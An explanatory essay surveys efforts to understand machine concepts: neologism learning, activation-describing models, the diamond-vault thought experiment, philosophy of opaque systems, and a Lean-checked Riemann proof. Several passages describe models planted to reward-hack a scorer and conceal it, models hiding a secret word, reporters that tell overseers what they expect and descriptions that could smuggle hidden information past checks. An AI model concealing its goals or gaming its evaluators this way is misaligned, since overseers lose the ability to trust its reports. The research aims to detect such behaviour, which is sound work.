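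Hewitt and colleagues doubt that human and machine concepts match even where they seem to overlap. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked how positive or negative a text was, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would label what it detects "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has examined.

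They conclude that people need neologisms, new words for machine concepts or for human concepts that machines lack. A useful word needs the right level of detail. Hardly anyone would need a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" is too broad to convey much. Similarly, a list of every number in a network is too detailed, and a record of only its outputs is too coarse.

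### Teaching a model a new word

A language model converts each word it reads into a vector before doing anything else. Neologism learning gives it one more:

1. Researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary and start it off with the vector of an unrelated word, such as "single".
2. They put the new word into ordinary requests, such as "How do I get promoted?" followed by a request for that kind of answer. They pair each request with one answer that fits the concept and one that doesn't.
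3. They keep the rest of the model fixed and adjust only the new vector, in small steps, until the fitting answers become more likely and the others less so.
4. They use the word in new requests, alone or combined with other words.

Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

The method can also capture the model's own preferences. Hewitt and colleagues had Google's Gemma model write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained a word, "good_M", on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for "extremely good_M" answers, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M" answers. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. But when they asked for an "extremely not good_M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on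 safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest.

People learn little more from a word like this alone than they did from "gloobish". They can use it and watch what happens, but they still have to find out what it means from examples or by asking the model.

### Words that work only for machines

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma new words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, and then asked it what the words meant. Gemma had learned the words only from examples, but it described the wrong-answer word as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

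To check a description, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. They scored the result as the share of the gap it closed between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples:

*gap closed = (result − normal) / (training examples − normal)*

One of the new words stood for single-sentence answers. Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences on average, and the training examples averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked for synonyms, Gemma's list included "lack". They then asked an unmodified Gemma for "a lack answer", and the average fell to 15.8 sentences. That closes about 65% of the gap:

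*(15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) ≈ 0.65*

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model that had never encountered the new word, reacted even more strongly, with its median answer shrinking from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it consistently affects the models but would puzzle a person. Google makes both models, so the effect may not extend to other companies'.

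On average, the trained words closed 92% of the gap, while the best one-word synonyms closed 39%. Longer descriptions, which Gemini wrote by summarising Gemma's answers to a dozen questions about each word, closed 83%.

A description can pass this test and still be wrong about the concept. The one for wrong answers scored 127%, meaning it produced worse answers than the training examples did. It consisted of instructions to reply with random strings of characters, cut sentences short or sound enthusiastic and slightly confused. A reader would not guess from these that the concept was simply "incorrect". The test measures how a description affects a machine, and people may understand the same words quite differently.

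All seven concepts were human ones, so the researchers could tell a good description from a bad one. Another experiment came closer to a machine concept. It trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the request contained the word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. The word let people control a property that they would find hard to recognise.

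### Are new words necessary?

Existing words may be enough if people use a lot of them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description might be possible for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are hard to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for new words, but the title of their paper is too strong, because the argument concerns convenience more than what people can understand. They may also concede too much about description, since Kuhn's students needed examples to learn "force", and some machine concepts may likewise be impossible to convey by description alone.

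Plain instructions work well for human concepts. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two new words for the Mistral 7B model. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and a plain instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the plain instruction did better than the new word, at 85.7% to 69.2%. When asked about the second word, Mistral occasionally coined others, such as "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to print the new word, so they are weak evidence of a concept that English lacks.

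Another objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow, as believers in natural abstractions might also expect. The overlap has grown as models have gone from barely finishing a paragraph to writing poetry and code. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer that this happened while machines were catching up with people. They argue that machines that surpass us will by definition do things we don't know how to do, and that models still react to tiny changes in a prompt that mean nothing to a person. Their point about surpassing us is stronger than the one about prompts, although a machine can also surpass people by using familiar concepts faster and more accurately. How far the gap will widen therefore depends on how much of a machine's advantage comes from new concepts rather than better use of familiar ones.

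### A model that teaches

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, the model talks with a person over several turns, offers help without waiting for the right question, and keeps track of what the person already understands. The person, in turn, forms a better idea of how the model works.

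Their example is an imaginary AlphaZero that can talk. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slower positional play, the program could introduce a concept called "super_chess_37", set puzzles slightly beyond the player's current ability and answer questions about them, whereas the real grandmasters had nobody to ask.

One way to test whether a model has taught someone a concept is to have that person predict new cases. For good_M, researchers could show people pairs of new answers and ask which one Gemma would score higher, before and after a lesson from the model. A second group could study scored examples instead of talking with the model. If both groups improved equally, the conversation would have been no more helpful than the examples.

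Such experiments are hard to run because the learner's replies change the lesson, so each conversation is different. Kim and colleagues suggest that a language model could sometimes stand in for the human learner. The "lack" result is a reason for caution, since a model might do well after a lesson that no person could follow.

They also warn that the approach relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. For high-stakes cases, they recommend inspecting the network directly, perhaps while talking to the model. Researchers would change parts of the model and ask it to explain the effects, much as brain surgeons talk to awake patients during operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its false explanations consistent with every change.

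### Describing a model's internal states in English

Inspecting a network directly usually produces numbers. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to put those numbers into words. They work from activations, the vectors that a model computes at a given layer and point in a text.

In one version of the task, from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a model describes what a direction in a network responds to. If the direction responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good description might be "city names". In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer any question about an activation. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it, and the oracle revealed both the game and the word. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points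 out that an oracle might only reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did away with the questions. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training rewards the verbaliser when the result is close, so nobody has to know the right description in advance. The measure of success is the share of variation that survives the round trip:

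*share recovered = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average vector)*

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the share recovered is 0.7. Both copies first learned from another Claude model's summaries of the text up to that point, which brought the share recovered to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as the share recovered rose.

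The descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 are much better on broad themes than on details. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of their claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about other details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring words.

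These percentages come from checking the claims against the text the model was reading. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning that way, so their accuracy could be higher or lower.

More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. Chen's *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but gained unsupported details. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, accounts for the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of aiming at one. It kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

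The most convincing successes come from models in which researchers planted a secret. Anthropic trained one model to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. The model had learned about the flaws from invented documents describing a fictional Oxford study. AI agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations worked out the cause of its behaviour without access to its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described how activations changed when models learned to conceal a word. For most of the models, the descriptions revealed the word.

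In both cases the secret was something English could already express. The descriptions leave out between a fifth and two fifths of the variation. That remainder could include concepts English has no word for, or it could consist of fine detail that nobody would want a word for.

### The translator and the simulator

Planted secrets help because researchers know the right answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what happens when nobody knows it. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show if the AI carries out a plan. Some plans would leave a convincing fake in the diamond's place. To forecast the camera image correctly, the predictor would probably have to represent the swap in some form, even though the image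 wouldn't reveal it.

People therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. They can grade its answers only in cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's state into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracked what was at every point in space, the translator would check whether the diamond's points lay inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

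| What happens | What the camera shows | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

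People can grade the first three cases, and both reporters get them right. The reporters differ only when people are wrong about what happened, so they score the same whenever the grades are correct. Mistaken grades would lead training to favour the simulator. If 10 of 1,000 training cases contained a perfect fake that the graders missed, the translator would match the graders' answers 990 times and the simulator 1,000 times.

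Preferring the simpler reporter might help, since the translator only has to look things up, whereas the simulator needs a model of how people think. But the further the predictor's concepts are from ours, the more complicated the translation becomes, while simulating a person gets no harder. This preference could therefore favour the simulator exactly when a machine's concepts are most foreign. Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases like this and don't claim that every network will behave this way.

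*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that the gap between what models represent and what they report is no longer purely theoretical. It cites evidence that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that their activations contain information about truth that researchers can find without labelled answers. This supports the idea that models have knowledge to elicit, but it doesn't show what kind of reporter will result from training. Anthropic's verbaliser raises a similar concern because its training started from summaries of the text, which contain what a reader could tell from it but not necessarily what the model had worked out.

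### Testing a translation without an answer key

Back-translation, the round trip that Anthropic's method uses, is the easiest test to automate. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discussed a similar idea in 2022, which many contestants had suggested in a contest that drew 197 proposals. They would reward a reporter if its answers helped another AI guess the predictor's activations. The centre objected that a reporter could hide information in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

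Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was not in the exact wording. But these changes preserve false statements along with true ones, so the researchers couldn't tell from them whether false content was carrying the information.

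*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. The researchers began training one verbaliser on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, its descriptions allowed reconstruction nearly as good as a normal verbaliser's (0.68 against 0.70), even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even the normal verbaliser's share of plausible claims fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%.

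A likely reason is that the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly. A verbaliser trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which is mainly about that word, reached 0.67. The round trip did remove useless material. In another experiment, the researchers added a call for the destruction of Carthage to every description Claude had written for the warm-up, and the verbaliser stopped repeating it within 100 steps of further training.

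*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a successful round trip shows only that a description identifies an activation, much as a library's shelf mark leads a reader to the right book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a consistent result from Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers that read the activations directly were better at sorting them into categories.

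Šekrst and Geld prefer a stricter test, intervening on the supposed concept. In a 2025 experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the feature had not represented Texas, the swap probably would not have produced that answer.

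Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar by editing descriptions of a model's activations. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another case, the user wanted odd numbers, but Opus had been giving even ones because its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led it to give odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit didn't contain the new answer.

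Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited vector might simply act like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not that it contains a belief about rewards. The Alignment Research Center also imagined a reporter that could detect interference with the predictor and give the answers a person would expect in the altered situation. Real models may not do this, but a model that fooled people in one way might also pass an intervention test they had designed.

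Predicting new cases is a good test in chess, because the program's next move shows whether a person was right. It works less well in the vault, because a human simulator's answers fit the way people already think. They could help people predict the video very well, and the video would never contradict them. The prediction has to be about something that would turn out differently if the description were false, such as whether a jeweller who tests the diamond will find glass.

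One of Anthropic's cases came close to this. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers suspected that some training examples mistakenly paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers. They searched the training data and found such examples.

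## What can we know from a machine we do not understand?

People often have to decide whether to act on a machine's result even though they have no translation of its concepts and, unlike Anthropic's researchers, no training data to search for confirmation.

### Two kinds of opacity

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) distinguishes two strengths of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if they don't know everything about it that matters to its result. It is essentially opaque if they could never know all of this, because of the kind of being they are. A car engine is opaque to most drivers, but not essentially opaque, because they could learn how it works. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because they are too fast and complex to follow. An ordinary laptop can carry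 out ten billion steps in a second. Someone who checked one step every second, day and night, would need more than 300 years to check them all.

Which steps matter depends on the person and on the available mathematics. One mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another considers trivial. Humphreys accepts that the opacity would disappear if someone found functions that solved a simulation's equations directly. The old computation would still be too long to follow, but nobody would need it.

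Paul Humphreys argues that machines are now better authorities than people in a growing number of scientific fields. People therefore have to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem he calls the anthropocentric predicament. Scientists have always seen the world from a human perspective, but the theories and diagrams they used were made to suit human minds. The representations in a simulation also have to suit the computer.

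Humphreys was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who thought that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Opacity alone doesn't prove them wrong, since we reasonably rely on our brains to recognise faces even though nobody can follow all the steps involved. We are less used to relying on an opaque process when no human could check the result by doing the same job.

### An instrument, a colleague and a program

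Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that research now needs so many specialists that often no one on a team can vouch for the whole result, or even has the expertise to check what the others did. She agrees with philosophers such as John Hardwig that scientists therefore have to trust one another. She means trust in a moral sense, which the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished from reliance. People we trust can betray us, as a colleague does by inventing data, but we only rely on a thermometer, so we are disappointed rather than betrayed when it breaks.

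On this view, ordinary instruments pose no special problem. A biologist may not know how her microscope works, but somebody does, and that person can answer for it. When she relies on the microscope, she trusts its makers, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers.

An opaque AI system breaks this chain. Its developers can answer for the training data and the tests, but none of them knows everything that matters about how the system reaches a result. Some of what they don't know may involve value judgements. For example, a program that looks for tumours has to balance missed tumours against false alarms, and it may strike that balance differently for some kinds of patient even though nobody decided that it should.

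Koskinen's standard may be too strict. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully knowing how it works. They rely on people who ran trials and can explain how. Koskinen could reply that a pill doesn't make anything like a judgement about each patient. That difference is real, but it seems to call for more thorough testing, by people who can answer for the tests, rather than complete knowledge of how the system works.

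Other scholars have argued that we should treat very accurate AI systems as experts, which would oblige people to rely on their predictions. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects this, arguing that expertise requires understanding, along with intellectual abilities that these systems do not show. For example, a tide table can predict tides more accurately than any fisherman, but it doesn't help anyone work out how a new harbour wall would change them.

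The argument is convincing for a program that only sorts images. It is harder to apply to a system that proves a new theorem by combining ideas from several fields, because using knowledge in new cases is a large part of understanding.

*Experts or Authorities?* proposes that a person who properly uses an AI system can form a hybrid agent with it, and that the hybrid can be an expert. Koskinen sees a dilemma in proposals of this kind. Some philosophers think a person and an instrument can form one agent only if the person can monitor the instrument, and nobody can fully monitor an opaque one. Others, such as Andy Clark, drop that requirement, but then the person has to take responsibility for something they cannot understand.

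A calculation shows what the human in such a pair might contribute. Suppose a program diagnoses a disease correctly in 95% of cases and a doctor in 90%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 patients, they will disagree on about 140. The program will be right in about 95 of these cases and the doctor in about 45. A doctor who knows nothing else should therefore follow the program whenever they disagree, but will then be wrong in almost a third of those cases. If the doctor understood the program well enough to recognise even some of the 45, the pair would do better than either alone.

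### Judging a system by its record

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek think scientists can justifiably rely on an opaque simulation if it consistently gives reliable results. According to Koskinen, they list several kinds of evidence for reliability, including formal testing, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. She agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out who is responsible.

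The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú goes further. In a 2026 article in the journal *Philosophies*, he proposes "xenoepistemics", a theory of knowledge that does not take human knowers as its model. He argues that we should evaluate a system without asking whether it believes or understands anything. What matters is whether it tracks the structure of its subject, and he suggests four properties to look for:

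- Reliability is how often the system is right.
- Robustness is whether its answers survive changes that shouldn't matter.
- Counterfactual sensitivity is whether its answers would change if the facts did.
- Domain transfer is whether it still works on a different kind of case.

A machine can have some of these properties without the others. In 2018 Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. Koskinen notes that the reason it works is not entirely clear. A record of millions of correctly labelled photographs would not have revealed this lack of robustness. In the same year, John Zech and colleagues tested networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and found that they did worse on images from outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. A network could also identify almost perfectly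 which hospital system an X-ray came from, so some of its answers may have depended on the hospital instead of the lungs.

Vallverdú also complains that whenever a machine masters an ability, critics decide that this ability was never what mattered. The complaint is fair about the word "knowledge", but it doesn't settle how much evidence we should demand before relying on a machine. He answers that someone has to validate the system independently, and acknowledges that this has limits when the system is opaque. People can measure reliability only where they have another way to find the right answer. The guards of the diamond in the vault had no other way, so a good record on easier cases could mislead them.

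In a related paper on what he calls alien epistemology, Vallverdú (2026) considers both machine thought and unusual forms of human thought, such as those of people with autism or synaesthesia. The comparison helps counter the idea that there is only one normal way to know things. But people who think in unusual ways can usually answer questions about how they reached a conclusion, and others have some idea of when to believe them.

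AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has about as good a record as an opaque system could have. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for half a century to work out the shape from the sequence. The organisers of a 2020 contest gave competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's predictions for the protein's backbone were typically off by about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method was off by nearly three. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, each with an estimate of how reliable every part is.

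Biologists understand some of what makes it possible to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. If two positions in a protein tend to change together across related species, they are probably close together in the folded shape, and researchers were already using this clue before AlphaFold. But nobody can state rules that would let a person predict the shape from the sequence nearly as accurately as the program does. If every copy of AlphaFold disappeared, biologists would keep the predicted shapes but could not predict new ones as well. The players in Brinkmann's experiment, by contrast, could keep using the machine's strategy without the machine.

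The lack of a theory matters most in unusual cases. In 2022 Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters gave AlphaFold the sequences of proteins with mutations that experiments had shown to disrupt their structure, and it still predicted the normal shape. Someone who knew why a protein holds together might have expected some of these mutations to disrupt it.

### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematics differs from biology because people can check a proof completely without understanding it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single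 line, where the real part of the number is ½.

One consequence is that Carl Friedrich Gauss's estimate of how many primes there are up to a number *x* can never be far wrong. If *π(x)* is the true count and *li(x)* is the estimate, then for every *x* above 2,657:

*|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π*

For *x* = 1,000,000, the right-hand side is about 550. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives the true count as 78,498 and the estimate as about 78,627, so the actual error is 129. Computers had confirmed such bounds for many numbers, but only a proof could cover every number.

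The proof consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that one computer is checking another's work. Claude is a statistical system that can make things up, whereas the kernel applies its rules literally. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

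The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. If the file had defined the zeta function wrongly, the kernel would have accepted a valid proof of a different statement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the statement was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and number theorists had examined it carefully. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

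The communities certified the proof the day after its release. By then, several independent checkers had accepted it, including two that have themselves been proved, relative to standard set theory, never to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The rules for its million-dollar prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

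The check meets most of Koskinen's demand. Nobody can answer for how Claude came up with each step, but the people who wrote the kernels understand them and can answer for them. Claude's own reliability doesn't matter, because even if its first 999 proofs had been faulty, the kernels' result on the thousandth would be just as trustworthy. By contrast, until someone tests a new AlphaFold prediction by experiment, the main reason to believe it is that so many earlier ones were right.

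### How much of it mathematicians understand

Alpöge did not fully understand his own proof when he released it. In a footnote to his announcement, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the footnote and reports that he had a machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical prose but considered it unreadable, at more than 250,000 pages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he told readers he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

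Other people quickly worked out the overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into three steps:

1. A certain weighted sum over the primes stays below a ceiling, slightly more than the square root of *x*, throughout some very long stretches of numbers. Such stretches exist however far out one looks.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, the sum would have to break through that ceiling somewhere in these stretches. So there is no such zero.
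3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line. A zero with real part 0.3, for example, would have a partner at 0.7, which the second step rules out. So there are none to the left either.

The guide describes the second and third steps as well understood. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first. For that step, Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof relied on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

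In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) tries to explain the proof in the style of traditional number theory. Two days after the release, he had a 265-page working draft, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but it only reduces the main inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it proves outright. Rubinstein had run the Lean checks himself, so he had excellent evidence that the theorem was true but still had no readable account of why.

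By 25 November there was also a shorter Lean version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein checked too. At 50 lines a page, the original would fill 340,000 pages and the shorter version about 1,500. A team could read 1,500 pages, but Lean code is written for a computer, so they would still have to work out the ideas behind it. Datta expects the translation into ordinary mathematics to take a while, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicts that mathematicians will spend months studying the proof.

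A draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI has the opposite problem. Mathematicians can read its roughly 900 pages, but he released it with gaps in the argument, and they are still working through it. A reader could learn something from it without knowing whether it proves the hypothesis.

People can understand some machine proofs as well as check them. Earlier in November, an AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage quantum computers can have on certain problems when the input is mostly random. Lean also certified that proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that human experts had gone through it and understood it. In August, Claude had produced a smaller result about the zeta function during a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic had Alpöge and another mathematician,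 Ralph Furman, study how it related to earlier work while Claude and a third employee prepared the Lean version. People may eventually understand the Riemann proof too.

### Options we have no concepts for

AlphaFold and the Riemann proof both answered questions that people had already asked. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers an AI so far beyond us that we would not know what to ask for. He assumes the AI is willing to follow instructions, and mostly sets aside the familiar worry that it would take them too literally. He worries that it would have options no human has thought of, which our concepts would fit badly or not at all.

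Humans can't give an example of an option they can't think of, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and asks how the ants could direct them using only ants' concepts. In one version, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they do nothing when a disease spreads, because medicine was never one of their tasks. In another, the humans may choose how to get the satisfaction of killing an anteater beside a colony, so they set up anteater farms. The ants could not have forbidden the farms in advance or understood an explanation of them afterwards.

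Stricter rules prevent some disasters but also rule out most of the help humans could give. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. Humans who may act only in ways that ants recognise can lead a sick ant away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to develop a drug against the fungus, and many colonies collapse.

Finally, Conitzer imagines a council that tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. The council decides to send some ants through space at nearly the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want, because ants that could understand the choice would be very different creatures. The council could instead do whatever it considered good for ants, but then the ants would no longer be giving the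 instructions.

The comparison with ants may make the problem look worse than it is, because people can learn new concepts and ants can't. Conitzer considers this reply and agrees that people still have much to learn, perhaps with help from AI, but he sees no reason to be confident that everything important is within our reach. As evidence, he points out that people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century.

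Quantum physics also supports a more hopeful view. Engineers use it to build lasers, and a surgeon can say what a laser should do without any intuition for how it works. Similarly, people may be able to direct a machine by describing the results they want, even if they can't follow its methods. This works only if they can describe everything about the result that matters to them. The farmed anteaters died beside the colonies, as the humans' goal required.

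People could rely on the Riemann proof because they understood a short statement of the theorem, and a machine could check the proof against it. Conitzer's ants can't write a similar statement of what they want. His argument applies fully only to an AI that exceeds us as much as we exceed ants. He accepts that many researchers may have more modest systems in mind, such as ones that are just much faster than people.

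### What a checked answer is good for

We can use a checked result without understanding it when we only need it to be true. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof covers a large part of that version, so many of these theorems now hold without the assumption.

One example is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. It checks a number *n* against a series of smaller numbers, and Eric Bach later showed that, if the broader hypothesis is true, it is enough to try those up to:

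*2(ln n)²*

For a 100-digit number, that means at most about 106,000 trials, which a computer can do quickly. If the number passes them all, it is now certain to be prime. The practical gain is small, because other reliable tests already existed, but nobody had to read the proof to get it.

An unexplained prediction can be enough too, if we will catch a mistake before it does much harm. A chemist can use AlphaFold to choose which of a thousand possible drugs to make first, because laboratory tests will follow. Using an opaque program to decide on a patient's treatment is riskier. Someone needs to understand enough to recognise an unusual case, or at least to know which kinds of patient the program's tests left out.

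Most mathematicians had expected for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and they wanted more from a proof than confirmation. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. No one can learn those new ideas from Lean's certificate. The proof also doesn't cover some wider versions of the hypothesis, and extending it to them would require knowing which steps still work.

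That someone could be another AI system, and Lean could certify its proof as well. Mathematics might then advance without people understanding much of it. They would still need to understand the theorems, if not the proofs, to decide which were worth having. The Riemann hypothesis was a good target because people had spent 167 years working out what would follow from it.
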